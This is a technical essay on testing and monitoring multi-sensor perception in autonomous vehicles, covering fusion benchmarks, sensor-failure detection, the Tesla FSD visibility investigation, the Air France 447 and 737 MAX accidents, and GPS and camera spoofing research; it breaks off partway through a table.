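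Uber's policy was therefore to rely on the operator in an uncertain emergency. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and a television show was streaming on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

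The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking were another channel that could have acted without her, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations and assumed ideal sensors, but a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

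Uber resumed testing that December, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It had changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It had also set rules for which system's braking command took priority. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

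## Testing the system with a sensor degraded or missing

In the Tempe crash, the sensors worked, but the software mishandled good data. A team also has to find out how its software handles bad data, and accuracy on clean data doesn't predict this well.

Most published tests of this kind use nuScenes, the driving dataset behind the camera and lidar error correlations given earlier. Researchers usually score a detector by its mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 100. For each of ten object classes, they gradually lower the detector's confidence threshold so that it finds more of the objects, record the share of its detections that are correct at each step, and average those shares. The mAP is the mean of the ten averages.

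In figures collected in *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026), FUTR3D, a network that combines cameras and lidar, scores 64.2 on clean data, while CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone, scores 59.3. In simulated snow, FUTR3D falls to 52.7, below CenterPoint's 55.9. The two networks differ in more than their sensors, but the cameras probably caused FUTR3D's larger drop. Two camera-only networks in the same comparison scored between 5 and 6 in the snow, so FUTR3D was still using images that held almost no useful information.

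Losing a sensor altogether can be much worse. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the score of TransFusion, a fused network, falls from 66.9 to 0 when testers delete the lidar data. DETR3D, a camera-only network, scores 34.9. TransFusion uses lidar to propose where objects might be and then adds evidence from the camera images, so without lidar it has no candidates to work on. Its training data always included a good lidar signal, and neither the training nor a test with every sensor working penalises it for depending on lidar.

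### A test procedure

The team can run most of the tests on recorded drives by damaging the data in software. The scene and the labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the damage.

| Test | How to run it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Each sensor alone | Train a separate detector for each sensor on the same recordings | The other single-sensor detectors |
| Fused system, clean data | Change nothing | The best single-sensor detector |
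| One sensor removed | Blank out its data, for each sensor in turn | The detector for the remaining sensor |
| One sensor corrupted | Add noise, dirt, fog or darkness at three or more severities | The detector for the other sensor |
| One sensor late | Delay its data, or repeat an old frame | The fused system on clean data |
| One sensor misaligned | Rotate or shift its assumed position by growing amounts | The fused system on clean data |
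| Two problems at once | Combine the damage from the rows above | Each problem by itself |

The team needs the single-sensor detectors in the first row, even though nobody plans to ship them, because the most useful pass mark compares the fused system with them. That pass mark, from *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), is that when one sensor fails, the fused system should do no worse than a detector that uses only the other. If it does worse, the paper recommends replacing it with two separate networks and merging their detections. That arrangement can still fail the test. For example, a vehicle that reports a person only when both detectors agree will report nobody if its thermal camera fails.

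The last row matters because problems can compound. Hao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?*, tested networks that draw lane lines and road edges from camera and lidar data. One of them, MapTR, kept 79% of its score on clean data when the cameras failed and 85% when simulated interference from other lidars (crosstalk) added false points. Multiplying those figures gives 67%, but MapTR kept only 58% with both problems present. A second network, HIMap, kept 54%, compared with 60% from the same calculation. Testing one problem at a time would therefore have made both networks look more robust than they were.

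The mAP also combines misses and false alarms into one score. A team that wants to tell an operator what to expect should count the two separately, at the threshold the vehicle will use.

### Retention and relative error

Researchers usually summarise these tests as a ratio:

retention = average score on damaged data ÷ score on clean data

The relative error, often called relative corruption error, is 100% minus the retention. Papers also use the names "mean resistance ability" and "resilience score" for versions of the first ratio.

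*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tests BEVFusion, the shared-map network from the previous section, using the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines the mAP with errors in an object's position, size, heading and speed. BEVFusion scores 70.3 on clean data and 58.4, 49.4 and 42.4 at three increasing levels of misalignment between camera and lidar. Averaging those three scores and dividing by the clean score gives a retention of 71%. The same calculation gives 67% for a lidar with fewer beams, 75% for fog in the camera picture, 77% for data that arrive out of step and 83% for motion blur. The mean of the five is 75%, so the relative error is 25%.

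Retention, the average score under damage divided by the clean score, can rise because the clean score fell. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *Repair Before You Fuse*, and their own results include an example. Their method raised one network's mAP retention from 80.1% to 81.4%. Its average score under damage rose from 57.03 to 57.49, but its clean score fell from 71.19 to 70.65. If the clean score had not changed, retention would have reached only about 80.8%, so roughly half of the gain came from the lower clean score.

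Averages also hide the worst case. MambaFusion, a network built by Narayanan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, scores 74.9 mAP on clean data and 68.5 averaged over simulated damage, a loss of about 8.5%. With a narrowed lidar field of view, it scores 46.0, a loss of 39%. The average also gives every kind of damage equal weight, however rare it is. A team whose vehicle works in fog one day in ten and never operates near another lidar should weight its results by how often each condition occurs.

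### What the driving benchmarks simulate

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* introduced nuScenes-R, which alters clean recordings to simulate seven kinds of sensor failure. Two affect the lidar. One restricts its field of view, and the other imitates weak echoes from individual objects by deleting each point on an object with a probability of 50%. Two affect the cameras, which either go missing or have dirty lenses. The researchers simulated the dirt by spraying mud on a transparent film, photographing it over a lens against a white background, and pasting the spots onto the recorded pictures. The other three are a camera that has shifted on its mount by up to 5 degrees, a camera that keeps delivering an old frame, and a lidar that does the same.

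The benchmark imposes one failure at a time and includes no fog or snow. Later papers often leave out its misalignment and delay tests and report only six failures: a lidar reduced to four beams, a lidar removed, a narrow field of view, weak echoes, missing cameras and mud.

nuScenes-C, which Dong and colleagues built in 2023 along with a sister benchmark called KITTI-C, has 27 kinds of damage in five groups: weather, sensor noise, motion, individual objects and alignment. Only the test data are damaged, so a network trained in the standard way meets the damage for the first time in the test, as *RoboFusion* (2024) explains. The published comparisons below cover 21 of the 27 and leave out the misalignment of camera and lidar. Nor do they include mud or the complete loss of a sensor.

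*MultiCorrupt* (2024) tested five leading fusion networks on ten kinds of degradation. It found that robustness depended on both the kind of damage and how the network combined its sensors. It focuses particularly on sensors that drift out of position or sample at different rates, so it complements the comparisons above. Essl and colleagues used five of its ten kinds of degradation, the ones in the worked example, at three severities each.

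All three benchmarks cover cameras and lidar on a car. They would not help a team choose between a thermal camera and a radar, but their methods of testing for dirt, delay and misalignment apply to any pair of sensors.

### Results with a whole sensor missing

The first tests on nuScenes-R, in 2022, showed that fusion networks tended to fail whenever something disrupted the lidar, and that adding cameras to a lidar improved the results only marginally. Networks published in the next two years, such as CMT, MetaBEV and UniBEV, raised the mAP score without lidar from zero to between 35 and 39. More recent networks do better, as this table shows.

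| Network | Both sensors | Lidar missing | Cameras missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (2022) | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
| CMT (2023) | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| UniBEV (2024) | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| MoME (2025) | 71.2 | 42.4 | 63.2 |
| SB-BEVFusion (2026) | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |
| MambaFusion (2026) | 74.9 | about 50 | about 64 |
| BEVFormer, cameras only | – | 41.7 | – |
| TransFusion-L, lidar only | – | – | 65.1 |

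The last two rows show single-sensor networks. A fusion network that loses a sensor passes if it does at least as well as the network built for the remaining sensor alone. Without lidar, MambaFusion passes, MoME passes by less than a point, and the other four fail. Without cameras, none of the six matches the lidar-only network, although three come within two points of it. The figures come from several papers whose networks differ in size and training, so gaps that small mean little. BEVFusion's nine-point shortfall is real, as is SB-BEVFusion's 22-point shortfall against the camera-only network.

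Much of the improvement in the newer networks comes from simply hiding one sensor during some of the training. Park and colleagues' network, MoME, trains with the lidar hidden in a third of cases, the cameras hidden in another third, and both present in the rest, so it can't reduce its training errors by relying on the lidar alone. SB-BEVFusion processes every training scene three times, once with both sensors and once with each by itself, and sends all three versions through the same later layers. When both sensors are present, it averages their features. When one is missing, it passes on the other's features unchanged.

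SB-BEVFusion gains much less when both sensors are present but damaged. Its NDS averages 53.2 over the five kinds of damage, against 52.7 for BEVFusion and 52.5 for UniBEV. The paper reports that SB-BEVFusion retains 76.8% of its clean score, the most of the three. But if its clean score is 69.7, as the paper states elsewhere, it retains 76.3%, slightly less than UniBEV's 76.6%.

Hiding sensors during training can help a system cope with a missing sensor but make it worse at handling imperfect sensor data. In Hao and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of its score that HIMap kept after a camera failure from 63% to 87%. But the share it kept with camera and lidar misaligned fell from 77% to 72%, and in fog from 76% to 71%. A plausible reason is that the network trains only with sensors that are either perfect or absent, never with one that is slightly wrong. Adding random damage to the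 training data and a new way of merging features brought HIMap's fog result back to 77%, but did not restore its result under misalignment.

### Separate branches and a router

MoME also changes the network itself. Like many recent detectors, it starts from a fixed set of candidate objects and refines each one into a detection or discards it. It does this with three decoders, one using only camera features, one only lidar features and one both. A small network called a router sends each candidate to one of the three, based on the camera and lidar features around the candidate's position. If mud covers the left side of the camera image, the router can send candidates there to the lidar decoder while the others still use both sensors.

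Park and colleagues use a router to choose a decoder for each candidate. They argue that running all three decoders and keeping the most confident answer would triple the decoding work and could let a poor detection outrank a good one, because the decoders' confidence scores are not on the same scale. They train the decoders first, then freeze them and train the router on examples where the right choice is known, such as the camera decoder when the lidar is missing.

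*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) adds information about the whole scene. Its network summarises the camera and lidar data into a single description of current conditions, and is trained to make that summary match a written description of things like weather and time of day. The router combines the summary with the local features around each candidate. It sends most candidates to the decoder that uses both sensors in clean scenes, and to the camera decoder if the lidar fails.

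The router is essential to SARFusion's design. With three decoders and no router, SARFusion scores 52.4 on clean data, compared with 70.7 for an ordinary single decoder. Adding the router raises the score to 70.8, and adding the scene summary raises it to 71.1, which is 0.4 points above the single decoder. The paper reports these comparisons only on clean data, so it is hard to tell how much of SARFusion's good performance in bad weather comes from the routing and how much from the rest of the network.

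### Results with a damaged sensor

The next table gives mAP scores on nuScenes-C's four kinds of simulated weather.

| Network | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 41.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| BEVFusion (2022) | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| RoboFusion (2024) | Both | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 67.2 |
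| SARFusion (2026) | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |
| MambaFusion (2026) | Both | 74.9 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.5 | 68.0 |

Progress has been greatest in fog, which lowered BEVFusion's score by 14 points but lowers SARFusion's by only two. Both 2026 networks, SARFusion and MambaFusion, are still weak in snow, where the older RoboFusion beats them by about two points. Zhao and colleagues describe SARFusion as the best under every condition they evaluated, but their comparison does not include RoboFusion. Narayanan and colleagues include it, and they attribute MambaFusion's loss in snow to both sensors being damaged at once, which leaves the network no good source to give more weight to. RoboFusion may cope better because it uses image features from a large general-purpose vision model and filters noise out of them.

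MambaFusion's results on other kinds of damage fit that explanation. Noise in the camera images lowers its score by about a point at most, because the lidar makes up for it. Noise in the lidar data lowers the score by between 5 and 12 points, so the cameras make up for the lidar less well than the lidar makes up for them. Apart from the narrowed field of view, the most harmful problem is errors in correcting the lidar points for the car's own movement, which lower the score to 51.0.

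The network handles small misalignments between the cameras and the lidar fairly well. One part of it estimates how far the camera features have shifted relative to the lidar features and moves them back. When the cameras were rotated by 1 degree and shifted by 10 centimetres, an intermediate version of the network lost 3.2 points of NDS with this part and 5.3 without it.

A sensor that delivers wrong data can do more harm than one that delivers none. Thai and colleagues reran MoME on nuScenes-C and found that moderate lidar crosstalk cut its mAP from 71.2 to 10.8, well below the 42.4 it scores with no lidar. BEVFusion, which fails without lidar, scores 67.3 under crosstalk, though that figure is an average over five severities and MoME's is for one. The likely explanation is that MoME's router was trained with working and missing lidars, but not with one that returned many false points.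 The 10.8 comes from a single rerun and is so far out of line with the other results that somebody should repeat the test.

### Repairing the damaged input

Thai and colleagues' own method is aimed at this situation. They freeze a finished detector and insert small correction networks where the camera and lidar features enter the fusion step. At the start of training the corrections are multiplied by zero, so the detector behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts only the corrections to improve detections, without requiring the repaired features to look clean. A team could add these networks to a system already in use without retraining the detector, but it would have to test the system again.

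On KITTI-C, which scores the detection of cars, this raised one network's average under damage from 73.7 to 77.0 and left its clean score almost unchanged, at about 86. The gains were largest in bad weather:

| Condition on KITTI-C | Original network | With repair | RoboFusion, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.9 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 | 85.3 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 62.2 | 86.5 |
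| Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 | 85.5 |

Repair recovers a good part of the performance lost to snow, but a network designed for damaged data from the outset does far better. Repair adds only 3.5 milliseconds to the network's 43.5. Adding it to MoME raised the crosstalk score only from 10.8 to 16.3. With the lidar removed, it lowered the score slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1, because there was nothing left to repair. The correction networks were trained on simulated damage, including a mix of twelve kinds of image damage, so some of the gain may come from having seen similar damage in training.

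### Simulated weather and real weather

None of the four 2026 papers reports results on recordings of real snow or fog. Zhao and colleagues cite the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset but, like the others, tested on simulated weather. The nuScenes dataset contains real rain and night driving, but the papers do not report results on those scenes separately.

How well a simulation predicts reality depends on the fault. Deleting a lidar's data almost exactly reproduces a loose cable, so a network that scores zero in that test will probably fail the same way on the road. Repeating an old frame reproduces a frozen sensor equally well, and rotating a camera's assumed orientation comes close to the effect of knocking the camera. Weather and dirt are harder to simulate.

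The measured effect of simulated snow varies widely between benchmarks. BEVFusion keeps 92% of its clean score in the snow of nuScenes-C. In the snow of KITTI-C, from the same designers, the network that Thai and colleagues repaired kept 40% before the repair. In the snow that Hao and colleagues simulated, their mapping networks kept between 20% and 30%. The tasks and networks differ, so the snow isn't responsible for the whole spread, but nobody could use these numbers to predict the effect of a particular snowfall.

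Simulated sensor faults can omit effects that occur in real driving. PointPillars, a lidar-only network, scores 27.7 on nuScenes-C with or without simulated rain. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* shows a case from a real rainy day in which a lidar on a commercial vehicle recorded a normal number of points from a white car and almost none from a black car beside it. The nuScenes-R benchmark imitates this by deleting about half the points on every object, which is too many for the white car and too few for the black one. The mud pasted onto camera images has realistic shapes because it came from photographs of real mud, but photographs taken against a white background cannot reproduce low sun scattering through a dirty lens.

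A bad result in simulated weather is stronger evidence of a weakness than a good result is of safety. For many faults, a team with a small ground vehicle can do better than simulation by unplugging a camera, smearing mud on a lens, or loosening a bracket by a degree, and then repeating its staged runs. The team can't produce real fog on demand, but it can use the few foggy days it gets to check the simulation. Suppose its day-camera detector finds 90 of 100 volunteers in clear air and 60 in real fog. The team sets the severity of the simulated fog so that the detector also finds 60 there, then runs the fused system in both real and simulated fog. If the fused system finds 85 people in simulated fog but only 70 in real fog, the simulation is probably missing an effect of fog on the thermal camera.

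## Keeping the sensors working in the field and noticing when they fail

The staged runs measured the vehicle's performance only on the days the team tested it. After delivery, mud, frost, rough tracks, maintenance and software changes all affect the sensors. Within a few weeks, the detection rates in the operator's manual may be wrong without anyone noticing, because the screen doesn't show what the sensors miss.

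### What changes after delivery

| Change | How it shows in the data | How to catch it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt or water on a window | A blurred or dark patch that stays put while the scene moves | Compare sharpness across the picture while driving | Wiping before each run, or a washer |
| Ice | Day picture blurs, thermal picture turns almost uniform | The same check, plus a thermometer at the window | Heater power |
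| Vibration | Missing frames and noise that increase with speed | Log missing frames against speed | Tightening bolts, reseating connectors |
| Knocked mount | A constant angle between the two cameras' directions to one object | Average that angle over many distant objects | Repeating the sensor calibration |
| Clock drift | An angle that appears only in turns | Compare both clocks with a common signal | Almost none once the clocks synchronise themselves |
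| Replaced part | A sudden change on the day of the repair | Compare recordings from before and after | Sensor calibration, a short staged run |
| Software update | Different detections from the same pictures | Replay stored recordings through both versions | Repeating the tests for degraded sensors |

A camera knocked out of alignment is easy to overlook because its images still look perfect. The sideways error in an object's apparent position is the object's distance multiplied by the tangent of the pointing error. With a pointing error of 0.5 degrees, an object 100 metres away appears about 0.9 metres from its true position, which is more than the width of a person (about half a metre). If the bolts that hold the camera are 10 centimetres apart, less than a millimetre of play at one of them is enough to cause this error.

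The software can find the error by taking many objects that both cameras detect and averaging the angle between the directions in which the two cameras see each one. If the angle for a single object varies by about 0.3 degrees, the average over 100 objects varies by only 0.03, so a steady half-degree gap stands out. The objects have to be distant, because two cameras mounted 20 centimetres apart see something 10 metres away in directions that differ by more than a degree even when the cameras are aligned correctly. The gap doesn't show which camera moved, but when the vehicle drives straight, each picture seems to expand from the point the vehicle is heading for. If that point has shifted in only one camera's picture, that camera has probably moved.

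Clock drift produces a similar gap. A cheap quartz clock can gain or lose 20 microseconds every second, or 72 milliseconds an hour. If the vehicle turns at 45 degrees per second after an hour of such drift, the two cameras' directions differ by more than 3 degrees, and the difference changes sign when the vehicle turns the other way. Repeating the sensor calibration every week doesn't fix this, because the error comes from the clocks.

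Ice is worse for the thermal camera than for the day camera. Water and ice absorb thermal infrared so strongly that a film a tenth of a millimetre thick blocks nearly all of it, although a person can see through the same film. Freezing rain may therefore disable both cameras within minutes of each other. Two 5-watt window heaters would prevent much of this, but they would draw nearly a tenth of the power that the example vehicle uses.

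Wiping a sensor doesn't remove moisture inside its housing. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes condensation forming between the lens and outer cover of Tesla's cameras in cold or humid weather, and reports that the cars sometimes fail to detect it. This comes from the site's commentary, not an investigation, but any sealed camera that gets cold at night can have the same problem.

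A repair can also introduce an error. A replacement camera of the same model has a slightly different focal length and sits at a slightly different angle, so it needs its own calibration. If the manufacturer has discontinued the model, a different model may also produce pictures unlike those in the training data.

Replaying stored recordings through an updated detector shows whether it misses people the old one found, which engineers call a regression. But if the update changes the software inside the camera, such as its noise filter, the old recordings no longer match what the camera would produce, and only new staged runs can test the change.

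If cleaning and checking the day camera takes 10 minutes per working day and the thermal camera takes another 5, the second camera adds about 21 hours of work per vehicle over 250 days, before any repairs. Skipping this work for a month may be worse, since the manual's figures are then for a cleaner vehicle than the one the operator has. One quick check is to have a volunteer stand at a marked spot 40 metres away before each shift and see whether both cameras detect them.

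### How a system notices that a sensor is failing

Between inspections, the vehicle has to check its own sensors. It starts by checking that each device delivers frames on time, that its timestamps advance, and that its temperature and voltage are normal. These checks catch a loose cable but miss fog, because the camera still works normally when fog obscures its view.

So the software also has to measure the pictures. It can track contrast, sharpness and the share of pixels that are completely white or black. Low contrast is ambiguous, though. A snowy field and a fogged lens can look much alike, and the software can easily mistake one for the other. (Thermal cameras add a complication of their own. Many of them close an internal shutter every few minutes to correct their pixels, which freezes the picture for about half a second and looks like a fault to a crude monitor.)

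The next step is to compare the sensors. Raising a warning whenever the thermal camera reports a person and the day camera doesn't is a poor test for faults. With the error rates used earlier, and assuming independent errors, the day camera fails to confirm about four in five thermal alarms even when both cameras are working properly, because posts and sheep cause most of those alarms.

Landmarks known to be there make a better test. Suppose the vehicle patrols the same route every day with a map of gateposts and building corners, and the day camera normally recognises each one 95% of the time. A healthy camera has about a one in 8,000 chance of missing three in a row, provided the misses are independent. With a landmark every 50 metres and a speed of 3 metres per second, the third miss comes about 33 seconds after the first. The map also helps when the cameras cannot check each other. In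 dense fog both may miss a gatepost and so agree, and only the map shows that it should be there.

Landmarks can provide a measure of visibility as well as a pass or fail result. If the camera usually detects a gatepost at 60 metres but today detects it only at 25, the range at which it detects people has probably fallen too. The vehicle can still drive safely at 3 metres per second, because it needs just over 5 metres to stop. But the operator needs to know that it can no longer report people at 60 metres.

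The software has to decide when a bad reading justifies a warning. If it checks the camera every 10 seconds through an eight-hour shift, it makes 2,880 checks, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false warnings a day. If the camera really degrades once in a five-day week, the operator receives about 14 false warnings for each true one. Requiring several bad checks in a row reduces the false warnings but delays the true ones. The designers can also set separate thresholds for slowing down and speeding up, so that a vehicle that has slowed for fog doesn't speed up again at the first clear picture.

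In the last step, the system responds to the failure. It can slow down until it can stop within the distance it still sees, stop completely, or hand control to a person. The right choice depends on what the vehicle can do without the failed sensor and on whether it can safely stop where it is. Stopping is unsafe for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, but the example vehicle can stop on its track in about two and a half seconds and wait, so its operator does not need to react quickly.

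### How much warning a person needs

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over from the automation when asked to do so in a non-emergency. Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop by itself.

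At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 29 metres per second. If fog limits the camera's view to 100 metres, a stopped vehicle comes into view 3.4 seconds before impact, so a warning triggered by the obstacle comes too late for many drivers. To be useful, the system has to warn drivers about the fog itself as soon as visibility starts to fall.

These figures also depend on a person being awake and near the controls. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a parked patrol car at a closed-off accident scene in California, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep while the car drove itself. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not independently confirmed his account.

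### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to watch the road. When Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it also built a system to detect degraded camera performance and added it to new and existing cars through a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating whether the detection system works since October 2024, after receiving reports of four crashes in poor visibility.

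By the time NHTSA closed the first stage of its investigation into Tesla's FSD on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, including glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

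The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. An earlier warning can affect a crash without preventing it, and the update apparently would not have affected the other six incidents. In March 2026 the regulator still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

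NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The number of cars covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. NHTSA says its concern applies to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", and it is examining six more incidents.

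In its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they were responsible for stepping in. Among other questions, it asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once one comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. A manufacturer that has tested its degradation detection should have those numbers.

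The regulator also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what testing supported the change. It wants to know how often the visibility software was right and wrong, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced needless braking in poor visibility. Tesla may have had an innocent reason for softening the alert, such as too many false warnings, but a quieter alert also gives an inattentive driver less time to react.

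In the letter, the regulator asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but the letter doesn't describe the document's conclusions. The regulator also quotes Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" and asks whether this matches what the system does in testing. Tesla has said publicly that its photon-counting software eliminates the effect of glare, and the regulator has asked for the tests.

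Nine crashes among millions of cars do not give a crash rate, and the documents do not compare FSD with human drivers in the same fog and glare. The true number could be higher, because Tesla told the regulator that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. The documents say only that the incident data "raise concerns", although Electrek wrote that the agency had "found" that the system fails to warn drivers. The documents also do not say that radar would have prevented the crashes. The alleged defect is that the cars failed to detect their own loss of visibility and warn the driver, which a camera-only car could in principle do.

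Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about the radar document, the photon-counting software and the details of each crash. The extension did not cover the question about the colour and chime. In mid-October the case was still open, with no recall. Electrek says the agency typically finishes such an analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

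### Air France 447: three identical probes and a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, heated forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 had three probes of the same model, and ice crystals blocked them at about the same time, according to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The speed on the captain's display fell from about 275 knots to 60 within seconds.

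The comparison between the probes worked. The flight computers rejected the readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode of flight control without the usual protection against stalling, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilots, flying at night in turbulence, suddenly had an aircraft that was harder to fly and a series of messages about the consequences of the fault. The BEA listed among the contributing factors that the cockpit did not clearly display the speed inconsistencies the computers had identified.

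The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The warning then stopped while the wings were still stalled, because the software treated the angle sensors' readings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correct action seem wrong. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

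The probes recovered within about a minute. The BEA examined 13 earlier flights that had lost their speed readings in similar conditions, and all had stayed under control. The ice was therefore survivable, and the pilots' reaction to the handover led to the accident. The crew had little relevant training because airlines practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings mainly at low altitude. Holding a known nose angle and engine thrust would have kept the aircraft near a safe speed without any airspeed reading, because each combination corresponds to a fairly predictable speed.

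Air France knew about the weakness and had decided to replace this model of probe. It received the first new ones days before the accident. European regulators later ordered airlines using the old model to fit at least two probes from another manufacturer. That makes the probes less likely to fail together, but the replacements are still heated tubes that depend on keeping ice out of a small opening.

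### Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors, one consulted

The A330's computers compared their sensors, but MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX, relied on one sensor at a time. The aircraft has a vane on each side of the nose that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS pushed the nose down when the vane it was using indicated too high an angle.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack vane was reading about 21 degrees too high, and the plane's automatic trim software, MCAS, responded by pushing the nose down more than 20 times while the crew countered it. In its 2019 final report, KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traced the false reading to a replacement sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor without noticing,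 and the investigators could not establish that anyone had tested the installation properly.

Two earlier chances to catch the fault had been missed. The aircraft was supposed to show an alert when the vanes disagreed, but because of a development mistake the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display. On the previous evening's flight, the same faulty vane had set off the same behaviour, and the crew had stopped it by switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. They had left that step and the continuous stall warning out of the maintenance log, so the mechanics looked for a different problem.

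On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The reading from its left vane had jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults originating in production, whereas the NTSB thought a bird or other object had probably hit the vane. The function again acted on one vane's reading even though the other vane's disagreed. An angle of 74.5 degrees is also physically implausible during an ordinary climb, so the software could have rejected the reading without a second sensor.

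The redesign that US regulators approved in November 2020 compares the readings of the two vanes and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also allows MCAS to act only once per event, with little enough force that the pilots can counter it. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. An essential function would need a third source to settle a disagreement.

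### Deliberate interference

Unlike ice, an attacker can choose which sensor to target, and where and when, so failure rates measured in tests are a poor guide to the risk from attacks.

Jamming overwhelms a sensor with noise or light. Ordinary checks usually detect it, because a jammed satellite receiver reports that it has lost its position. Spoofing, which feeds a sensor false signals, is harder to detect because the data look normal. *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (Bhatti and Humphreys, 2017) describes a sea trial in which researchers used spoofing to take a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. Small false shifts in position resemble the effect of ocean currents. The paper proposes comparing the GPS position with one predicted from the ship's compass and speed log, at intervals chosen to minimise the chance that the ship leaves its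 safe corridor undetected. This requires no new sensor, because ships already carry both instruments.

Combining sensors does not automatically protect a system from one sensor's false readings. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested a production-grade program that estimated a car's position from satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors. In simulation on six recorded drives, false satellite positions pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the wrong lane of traffic in at least 91%. When the other sources were uncertain, the program gave the false position so much weight that it dominated the estimate. Limiting how far any single source can move the estimate would address that weakness, but it would also slow recovery when the other sources are wrong.

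The same thing can happen in object detection. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024) attacked only the camera input of six networks that combine cameras and lidar. All six were vulnerable, and in one test the detection score fell from 0.824 to 0.353 out of 1. The unaltered lidar data still held the information, but the networks had learned to rely partly on the camera.

How much an extra sensor helps depends partly on the rule that combines the alarms. With two separate detectors, the rule affects an attacker as follows.

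| Attacker's aim | Vehicle reports on either alarm | Vehicle reports only if both agree |
|---|---|---|
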